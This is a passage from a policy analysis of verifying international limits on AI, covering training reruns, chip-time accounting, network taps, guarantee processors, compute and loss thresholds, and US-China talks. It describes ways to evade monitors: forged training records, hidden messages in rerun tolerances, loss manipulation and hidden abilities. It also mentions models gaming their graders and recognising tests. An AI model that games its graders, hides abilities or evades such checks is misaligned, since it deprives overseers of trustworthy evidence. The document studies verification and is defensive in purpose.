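where ε is a tolerance that depends on the normal drift and the length of the segment. If inspectors set it too low, honest developers will fail. If they set it too high, a cheater will have room to alter the record. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar test to commercial AI services, using hashes to show that nobody has changed the stored data and a tolerance to check the repeated arithmetic.

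Suppose a training run lasts 60 days and the developer takes a snapshot of the whole model every hour, dividing the record into 1,440 segments. Rerunning 30 of them takes about 2% of the original compute. If the developer falsified 10% of the segments, the sampling formula used earlier for missing chips gives the inspectors a 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, chance of picking at least one falsified segment. A trusted cluster a tenth the size of the original would need between 12 and 13 days to rerun the 30 segments.

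If the developer falsified only 1% of the segments, about 14 hours of training, inspectors would have a 26% chance of catching it. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to rerun nearly 300 segments, which would take a fifth of the original compute. Random reruns are therefore good at exposing a false account of the whole run, but less likely to catch a short forbidden stage, such as a few hours of training on dangerous biology. Testing the finished model might reveal what it learned in such a stage.

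Step 3 would take a fairly small staff. Shavit considered a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which together would have somewhat more computing power than existed at the end of 2025. About 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could have a 90% chance of catching any run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. For runs of 10^26 operations, about a tenth as many would be enough, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips. These estimates assume that the chips take their snapshots reliably, and Shavit's built-in software is still only a proposal.

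The main unsolved problem is forgery. Researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the rerun test with false training records, and a government might willingly spend twice the cost of a run to conceal it. Shavit suggests several defences:

- The developer has to start every run from random numbers that inspectors can reproduce, so that it cannot pass off one long run as several short ones.
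- It has to commit to its settings and data before training starts, when it cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain.
- Inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

Committing to training data in advance does not work well for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data does not exist until training begins. Shavit left finding a provably secure method to later research.

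### Accounting for all chip time

A genuine record of one training run does not show what else the developer was doing. To prove that no forbidden run took place, the developer has to account for all the time on all its chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four checks:

- whether the declared jobs took place as described
- whether those jobs followed the rules
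- whether anything else ran on the declared chips
- whether there are undeclared chips elsewhere.

A site with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The developer would list every job, much as Dean and Larsen want companies to do in their compute accounts. Inspectors would rerun a sample, including small jobs, because a snapshot alone does not reveal whether it came from a short run or a long one. They would then add up the chip time that the jobs should have taken. If the jobs accounted for 95% of the chip-hours, 3.6 million would be left unexplained. At 40% efficiency, the developer would need about 19 months of unexplained chip-hours at that rate to reach 10^26 operations.

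A developer could run a job at full speed, declare that it ran slowly, and use the time saved for something else. To catch this, inspectors would need to know how fast an arbitrary job could have run on that equipment, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Jobs unrelated to AI are also difficult to check, since a climate simulation, for example, leaves no model to inspect. Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring until somebody finds a reliable way to recognise such work, but a government could hide a training run on those chips.

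### Checking models in use

To verify compliance with rules on deployment, monitors would also need to check whether the model answering requests is the one the developer declared, whether its safeguards are running, and whether chips set aside for inference are secretly being used for training.

To check which model a data centre is running, inspectors need a reliable record of requests and answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between the data centre's chips and the outside world and hash everything that passed. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. They could later pick some at random and ask the developer to take the original data to a secure facility, where computers would rerun the requests on the declared model and check whether the answers matched.

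Checking 3,200 random records would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that had misreported one record in a thousand. If the developer used a different model for only one request in a million, the chance would be about 0.3%. Random checks are therefore good enough to stop a company from giving most customers an untested model, but not to find a few dangerous uses among millions of harmless ones.

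Small rounding differences can also change a model's choice of words, so rerunning the model may not reproduce an honestly reported answer. Inspectors therefore have to allow some variation, which a cheater could use to carry hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues' device blocks several other ways to hide data by rewriting the free fields in each packet's header and evening out packet timing. It would make smuggling out a secretly trained model much harder, but would not prevent the training itself.

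The secure facility could check safeguards in a similar way. If a developer declared that a filter screened every request about pathogens, the facility's computers could run the sampled requests through that filter and compare the results with what customers received. This would show that the filter was running, but testers would still need to assess how well it worked.

Hidden training on inference chips is the hardest of the three. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out what would make its author confident of slowing such training substantially, given current algorithms. Any one of three measures would do:

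- **Proof of work or memory.** The chips regularly show that declared work occupied their processors or filled their memory, accounting for more than 95% of the computation.
- **Memory wipes.** The operator erases the chips' memory every few minutes, which destroys the unfinished results that training depends on.
- **Stricter reruns.** Inspectors repeat the outputs so precisely that hidden messages could make up less than 0.01% of the data, which leaves almost no room for the updates that chips exchange in training.

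The author knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels.

Simpler measures could make hidden training slower in the meantime. Inference needs far less communication between chips than training does, so an agreement could require the owner to disconnect the fastest links on chips reserved for inference. Inspectors could check the cabling by eye. Slow connections raise the cost of training but do not prevent it, as the thousands of small sites in the last section show.

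### What each device would reveal

Some of these instruments can themselves expose secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic field. A current sensor that takes thousands of readings a second might also reveal more than whether a chip is training, so the developer has a reason to prefer a slow meter on the main cable, which will give inspectors less information. One compromise is to let the sensor analyse its readings on site and send out only an alarm.

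| Device | What it does | What inspectors learn | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | The chip signs a statement of its identity and software | Which approved software it is running | Someone with the chip extracts its key |
| Guarantee processor | A second processor watches the chip from inside a sealed case | Agreed facts, such as "under 10^26 operations" | A factory adds a back door |
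| Power sensor | Measures electricity use from outside the chip | How busy the chip is, and roughly what it is doing | Hidden work imitates declared work |
| Network tap | Hashes the data on a cable | When data moved and roughly how much | Data leaves by another route |
| Secure rerun facility | Repeats sampled work | A verdict in an agreed format | One side tampers with the computers |

Attestation is the closest to ordinary commercial use, since security features in some AI chips already let a customer confirm what software a rented machine is running and encrypt data so that the machine's owner cannot read it. These features are useful when the customer and chipmaker trust each other. But Shavit notes that security specialists generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to a chip to be able to defeat them, so inspectors would still have to examine a sample of chips for damage.

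*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing the AI chip and a second chip, a "guarantee processor", in a case that detects tampering. The guarantee processor would see all the data and instructions going in and out. It could combine its findings with those of other chips and sign a statement about a whole training run, for example that total compute stayed below a limit, without revealing the figure. If somebody opened the case, both chips would erase their secret keys.

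The same processor could also enforce rules. It might block any model running without its safeguards, or stop working if the owner failed to install an update every three months. Enforcement would make the processor more useful against a government that did not care about being caught, but rivals might have the same objection to it as to the expiring licences in the last section. Petrie and colleagues would let anyone inspect the design, and suggest that changing the rules could require several states to agree. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

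An open design does not prove that the factory built the chip as drawn, so Cankaya and colleagues avoid any processor that both sides must trust. In their network device, a passive splitter copies the light in the outgoing cable, which lets the developer check that only the agreed hashes reach the inspectors. They reason that rivals will find it easier to inspect the splitter, which is a piece of glass, than a chip with billions of transistors.

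*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, extends this principle to the rerun facility. Each side would rely on computers it had made itself, and the machines would repeat one another's calculations and compare the results. The original data would never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. The draft also notes that a mismatch could come from a software fault or a cosmic ray as well as from cheating. The agreement would soon collapse if every mismatch led to an accusation, but it would not deter cheating if the developer could always blame a malfunction. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on how the developer would reveal more, stage by stage, until they could tell a fault from a violation.

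### The six layers of Baker and colleagues

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, meant to be largely independent, so that a cheater has to defeat all of them. They drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and considered only violations that would occupy thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it contributes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed logs of what each chip ran | Nobody has compromised the design, factory or keys |
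| Network taps | Evidence from the data that chips exchange | The taps cover every link, and analysts can work out what ran |
| Power meters and other sensors | An independent check on the total amount of work | Hidden work cannot pass as waste, and reruns expose false records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of secret work or false declarations | Enough people know, and some can report safely |
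| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff cannot all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked files | Spies can get access, and other governments believe them |

The two layers based on taps and sensors share weaknesses that could make them fail together. Both may need a trusted cluster to analyse the evidence, so a flaw in that cluster could defeat both. Both also depend on guards and cameras at the same building, and neither can detect anything at a site that the inspectors have not found. The three layers that depend on people could also fail together if a government used a small, loyal team, kept its members isolated and coached them for interviews.

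Chip security and whistleblowing are less likely to fail together, since a back door in a chip wouldn't stop an engineer from speaking out. But a government that made its own chips and ran a secret project with a few dozen people might defeat both. Inspectors would then have to rely on taps, sensors and foreign spies.

Baker and colleagues add that a cheater will look for the weakest of the four checks. If inspectors had a 99% chance of catching a false job description but only a 25% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheater would build the data centre, and the whole system would have about a 25% chance of catching the cheater. Improving the checks on what known chips are doing would add little until inspectors got better at finding hidden ones.

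### What inspectors could use now

Ansari found that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. Cloud companies already record which customers use which chips and for how long, and regulators could use those records almost immediately. Software can identify AI training from a cloud provider's data with about 95% accuracy when customers are not trying to hide it. These methods suit domestic regulation, where a company that lies to its government risks prosecution, but they would not satisfy a rival state.

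Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant meters inside chips, and another four years to get enough of them into use. If work had started in April 2026, the meters would have become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. That time would go into designing and testing the hardware and then replacing chips already in use. The added circuits could be small, since one design would spread 10,000 security blocks across a chip and take up less than 1% of an H100. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers added them for debugging, and the chip's owner could probably tamper with them.

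Network taps and power sensors might be ready much sooner, because data centres could add them to existing chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The working draft aims for a system that governments could install within weeks or months, at less than a tenth of the cost of the chips. Nobody has yet built and attacked this equipment at full scale, and the most advanced tests so far involve a single chip or a simulated data centre. Baker and colleagues think determined states could get round the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

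If governments signed an agreement next year, inspectors would rely mostly on people and simple equipment. They could live near the largest sites, question staff, compare job lists with billing records, check the cabling of inference chips, and put a meter on each main power cable. They could still miss a well-disguised job that used a few per cent of a site's capacity.

Monitors could start collecting evidence before they can analyse it. Shavit suggested in 2023 that companies publish hashes of their training records straight away, which takes little effort and commits them to one version of those records. Once trusted clusters exist, inspectors could rerun training segments from earlier years, if the developer had kept the data. This might deter a developer that expected the agreement to last, but it would do less to stop one that needed only a few months to finish its project.

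## Whether computing power still measures what needs limiting

Even a perfect record of every chip's activity would be of limited use if the number of operations used to train a model no longer indicated what the model could do. Critics of compute thresholds got their best evidence so far on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models were at the frontier.

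### How training compute became the legal test

In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and other researchers working with OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably with scale. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text. When developers increased model size and data together, the loss was roughly proportional to

C^(−0.05),

where C is training compute. Ten times as much compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%. Models with lower loss were generally better at other tasks too, so developers could estimate from compute how good a model would be before they trained it.

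Training compute is also easy to estimate. For the usual kind of language model,

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in its training data. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion such numbers and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Llama 3 falls between the two best-known legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models or change the threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, covering anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with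 more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over scope like this one may seem small but have often held up legislation.

Lawmakers chose compute partly because a developer knows the figure before training, when there is no model to test yet. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that these laws assume developers get better models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

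### Frontier models under the threshold

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported the Claude figures. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Claude models needed. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

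IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, said the same day that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models. He added that relying on it alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That belief is favorable to Anthropic, but a company trying to escape regulation would hardly have published the figures.

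The strongest models may still take a lot of compute to train, despite the disclosure. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" Claude models leaves room for the largest ones, sold as Fable and Mythos, to have used more. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, matching it would still take 10^26. Nesov is an outsider, however, and had overestimated the compute used for earlier Claude models. According to the same discussion, Anthropic's figures include training after the pretraining stage, so the models did not stay under 10^26 because later training was left out.

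### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly algorithms improve. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers rarely have scores on the same test for an old model and a new one. Ho and colleagues used the overlaps between models and benchmarks to place them on a single scale, which let them compare the compute behind similarly able models from different years. They estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, somewhat faster than earlier estimates.

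If efficiency improves by a factor of a every year, a model that takes C operations today will take

C / a^t

after t years. The table applies this to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column gives the number of H100s needed to train it in 90 days at 40% efficiency, compared with about 32,000 now.

| Gain in efficiency | FLOP needed in one year | FLOP needed in two years | H100s needed in two years |
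|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 3,600 |
| 6-fold a year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 890 |
| 6-fold every six months | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 | about 25 |

The bottom row shows what would happen if AI doubled the speed at which researchers improve algorithms. At the middle rate, compute requirements would fall tenfold in about 15 months. Cutting California's threshold tenfold, to 10^25, would therefore offset only about 15 months of progress.

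The calculation assumes that a past average will continue and that two models with the same benchmark score are equally dangerous, although a benchmark may not test the ability that matters. It also assumes that whoever trains the later model knows the new methods. Leading companies keep many of them secret, but employees change jobs, spies steal files, and *Plan A* would have everyone publish their research.

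The calculation also assumes that methods developed on large training runs work as well on small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might make a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient but a 10^20 FLOP run only 10% more efficient. If many of the gains depend on scale in this way, a covert project with a few hundred chips would benefit much less than the table implies, and low compute thresholds would lose their effectiveness more slowly than high ones.

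How much the erosion matters depends on the danger. A government that fears its rival will gain a decisive lead may not worry much about a secret copy of today's best model in 2028, when both sides openly use better ones. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays just as dangerous even after better models exist. A limit on compute relative to everyone else's, like the one in *Plan A*, can address a lead but does little about dangers that come from a fixed level of ability.

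### What a limit on training runs misses

A company with a million chips as fast as the H100 could perform 10^26 operations in about three days at 40% efficiency, using less than 1% of its annual capacity. A limit on the size of a training run does not determine how the company uses the other 99%.

Some computing power goes to reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's post that show how much this stage can add. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses but scored 127 and 149. The tests were run under different conditions, so small differences may mean little, but 22 points is about as much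 as many developers gain in a year or more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on Epoch's own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

SB 53 counts the compute used for later reinforcement learning together with that of the original run, and the AI Act also counts compute used to make artificial training data. But to apply these rules, inspectors must connect every later job to the model it changed. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because much of its compute is used to have the model attempt problems, which looks like ordinary inference from the outside.

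Neither law counts experiments towards a threshold, because they are separate from any finished model. A developer might try a thousand ideas at 10^22 FLOP each before choosing a few for the next large run. Together those experiments would use 10^25 FLOP, but none would come near a legal limit. The algorithmic gains in the table come from such experiments.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. A model with 100 billion parameters could therefore write a trillion tokens of worked answers for 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and a model a tenth of its size could train on them for 6 × 10^22. The smaller model might not match the larger one, but it could gain much of the benefit of a training run hundreds of times larger than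 its own.

By the same arithmetic, a finished model can generate three times as many tokens as it was trained on, using the same amount of compute as its training. A developer could use that compute for longer reasoning about hard problems or for thousands of copies working in parallel, and a training threshold would not cover either.

### Lower thresholds and broader caps

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature has to act on them. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (Orrick, 2025) warned that nothing guarantees the thresholds will keep pace. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower the threshold to 10^25 and require embedded evaluators.

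Legislators could instead write the decline into law, for example by dividing the threshold by six every year, but they would need to know the right rate. After three years, a threshold based on sixfold gains would be eight times lower than one based on threefold gains. The sixfold version would also soon cover ordinary research. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, three annual cuts would bring it to about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, not far above the roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP used in the small 2025 experiment on filtering data.

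A revenue test like SB 53's $500 million threshold can spare small developers from the heaviest duties, but it also exempts any small company that builds something dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

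Another approach is to limit all of a developer's compute, or all the compute it spends on research. This cap would cover reinforcement learning, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting a large job into small ones. It should also slow improvements in algorithms, though not stop them, if researchers need large experiments to find better methods.

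A second California bill, SB 27, would limit the share of compute that goes to research, much as Dean and Larsen propose. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply from April 2027 to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over 12 months and had trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. The compute threshold would thus help determine who must comply, while the cap would limit how they use their compute. Developers would also have to wait a set period after last changing a model before using it to automate research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

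The delay addresses something a compute cap misses, since a much better AI researcher could get more out of the same chips. To enforce it, inspectors would have to know which version of a model was running and what its users were doing with it, which they could not learn by counting chips. The research share also depends on how the company classifies its work, so inspectors would need job records and someone competent to read them. An agreement that capped a country's total compute could rely mostly on counting chips, but it would restrict hospitals and banks along with AI companies.

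### A limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limiting the quality of what comes out of pretraining instead of the compute that goes in. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of the abilities of modern AI come from training a very good predictor of text, so developers should compare models by how well they predict. Loss is the average of

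−log p

over all the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, e raised to the power of the loss when the logarithms are natural. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. These limits have a clear advantage over a compute threshold because a better pretraining algorithm lowers the loss, and so brings the developer closer to the limit, even if compute stays the same.

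OpenAI also published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, OpenAI would have taken 11 months to cross a window as wide as the one Pachocki named, but at the new rate it would take less than seven weeks. Any agreed series of limits would therefore need either milestones that researchers could reach quickly or a willingness to stop for long periods.

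Nobody is sure what the acceleration means. Radar Digital notes that measures of capability have not sped up as much. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but does not rule it out, because the test text is small and comes from OpenAI's own code. He also points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Users saw enormous improvement in those years, but almost all of it came from later stages of training, so a limit on loss would have done little to slow it.

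Kaplan's main objection is therefore that companies unable to improve pretraining would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder. That has its own alignment problems, because a model may learn to satisfy whatever grades it instead of doing what its developers want. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods and apply them as soon as the limit rose. Kaplan does value loss as a research tool, and published Anthropic's own losses in reply.

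The two companies' figures are hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose a model's errors on a file add up to 200. The loss is 0.80 if the file is divided into 250 tokens and 0.67 if it is divided into 300, so the same model would be short of Pachocki's window with 250 tokens and past it with 300. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this particular problem.

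Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily prepare a shared test text. They worry more about deliberate manipulation. For example, a developer could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would then give zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss would be infinite even if it were extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company might change its training objective or data in ways that raised the loss and could not clearly be called cheating. The auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

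Larsen and colleagues nonetheless support the proposal, although they prefer others, including Larsen's own plan for compute accounts. They accept that unused algorithms would accumulate under the limit and could be stolen, or could cause a sudden jump when the limit was lifted. But every way of slowing AI creates a similar potential for faster progress later. For example, a company that moves its chips from research to serving customers can move them back. They think the time gained is usually worth it, and that limiting pretraining experiments as well as finished models would reduce the backlog of unused algorithms.

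The test takes little computing power. Measuring the loss of a model with a trillion adjustable numbers on ten million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or half a day on a single H100 at the usual efficiency, though the model would have to be split across several chips. The secure rerun facilities described earlier could therefore run the test, but only if the developer handed over the right version of the model, from before reinforcement learning, and proved that the test text had not been in its training data.

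### Testing what models can do

Kaplan would rather consider a combination of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building their successors they already do. Outside evaluators with access to the company would help check the results. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise defines pacing by when AI reaches a given level of capability, regardless of the compute used. California officials took a similar approach in November, recommending testing throughout training and deployment and a power to cap AI's use in designing its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

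Capability is closest to what people fear, and a good test would measure the combined effect of algorithms, reinforcement learning and distillation. But a test comes after at least part of the training, when the company already has a model that someone could steal. Testers also have to decide how long the model may reason and what tools it may use, because either can change the score. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

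Rival governments would have another difficulty, since the side that owns a model would rather not let the other question the model about weapons. The measures differ a good deal in what inspectors would have to see.

| What the rule limits | What it misses | What inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for one model | Better algorithms, experiments, distillation and inference | Chip counts and records of training jobs |
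| The same, with a falling threshold | Gains faster than the planned fall | The same, for ever smaller clusters |
| Total compute | Better use of the same chips | Mostly chip counts |
| Share of compute spent on research | Growth in total compute, and mislabelled work | Job records and some knowledge of the projects |
| Pretraining loss | Reinforcement learning and inference | The model before later training, and its training data |
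| Tested capabilities | Abilities that the test or the model fails to reveal | The finished model, and proof that it is the one in use |

### What chip monitoring can still do

There is strong evidence against using a fixed number of operations to limit how dangerous models can be. Anthropic has built frontier models below California's threshold, and at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, many more developers will be able to do so within a year or two. A figure like 10^25 is still useful for deciding which developers must give the government information or admit evaluators, as AB 1 and SB 27 would use it, provided someone revises it often. If the threshold then missed a model, the government would go without a report but would not lose all protection.

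Cheaper training undermines chip monitoring less than it undermines the threshold. A government that wanted to slow its rival could cap total research compute and check the cap with chip registers and job records, even if the final run took few operations. Frontier companies would not be competing for so many chips if they needed only a few days on a cluster. Cheaper training still reduces the margin for error. backslashN fears that *Plan A* underestimated covert projects, which could use published algorithms on unmonitored chips, and a reply suggests that the slowdown therefore could not last as long. This seems right. The plan's secret project could finish a run of 10^26 operations in six days, so it would lack compute for experiments long before it lacked compute for a final run.

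How long monitoring stays useful therefore depends on whether finding better algorithms takes large experiments. If it does, limiting total compute will remain reasonable even as the cost of each model falls. If AI researchers can make most of the same discoveries on a few thousand chips, a hidden site could keep up with the open ones. Davidson suspects that dependence on scale will not slow AI-driven research much, because companies probably remeasure their algorithmic progress every few months at the scale they currently use. He wants them to publish how their gains vary with scale, which would help negotiators decide how small a hidden cluster must be for them to overlook it.

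## Whether rival governments and the companies would accept monitoring

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Monitoring would require much more of them. Each would have to fear where a race might lead, prefer the terms on offer to racing, control its own companies and accept some exposure of secrets. They would also have to agree on who inspects and what happens to a country caught cheating.

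### What the two governments have agreed

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments published almost identical passages about AI, neither of which mentions limits, inspections or chips. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". The names differ only because the Trump administration calls all AI super intelligence. Both governments also promised a channel for reporting incidents, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists as a separate point of agreement.

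It is unclear how much of a U.S.-China channel exists. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, writes that it may be only an arrangement for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier to telephone each other in a crisis, or it may be a more formal project that neither Trump nor Beijing has clearly approved. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

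Chinese commentators have paid more attention to who defines an incident. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) reports that the two sides had not settled who decides whether something threatens national security, and that China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone. The state-media account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, wanted the next talks to produce a common grading of risks. It also wanted rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and on what to do if a side fails to report. This is commentary, not an official position, but a penalty for failing to report would move the channel closer to an enforceable agreement.

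When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also almost impossible to check from outside, because an officer who approves whatever the software recommends is still involved.

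### Whether they fear the same thing

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control" AI. After meeting Xi, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi was more cautious, saying that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026)). But when Amodei and other company leaders called that month for slower development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering".

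Leicht and Singer (2026) quote that response in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, but Singer does not expect it to be permanent. He thinks it reflects a suspicion that Washington wants to contain China's economy. He also thinks Beijing may reconsider once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. This is plausible, since American company leaders changed their minds after alarming incidents in their own laboratories, although Trump had heard about the same incidents and did not change his.

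Both governments have reason to fear accidents. According to a CNN story retold by Huxiu, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in the spring because an AI chatbot had wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The talks that produced the incident channel began two days after CNN published the story, though neither government has connected the two.

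Fear of this kind is enough to justify a hotline, which costs little and restricts neither side. Governments would need a stronger fear to accept a limit on compute, namely that AI itself could become uncontrollable or that a race could end in war. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concluded from the September visit that neither side intends to slow down. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, also thinks a sweeping agreement is unlikely, but believes the two sides could cooperate on the most dangerous risks.

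### Permanent second place

China might refuse to slow down while it was behind, even if it feared superintelligence. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not sign a pacing agreement that leaves it in second place for good. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The obvious target is trade in AI chips.

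A simple calculation shows how such a threat could work. Suppose China expects to overtake the United States with probability q if the race continues, and that overtaking is worth V. Suppose also that pacing would reduce the probability of a disaster costing D by an amount d. If the agreement froze the present order, China would be better off signing only if

d × D > q × V.

If q is 30% and d is 10 percentage points, the disaster's harm to China has to be more than three times the benefit of overtaking. If American pressure cut q to 10%, the harm would only have to exceed the benefit.

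The United States could get the same result by offering China better terms. If the agreement left China a 20% chance of catching up, China would lose only the other 10 points by signing, the same as if pressure had cut q to 10%. *Plan A* offers something like this by letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. But the United States would then be giving away the lead it wants to protect. Of the three changes, only new evidence of danger, which raises d for both sides, requires neither side to give anything up.

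Nobody knows how likely China is to win a race or how much it would lose from a freeze, but both depend on the size of the American lead. If the lead is small, China has a better chance in a race, but it would also lose less from a freeze. Huxiu cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one on a scale based on which answers people prefer. With that lead, the American model would win about 55% of comparisons. Preferences in conversation are a weak guide to who leads in research or cyberattacks.

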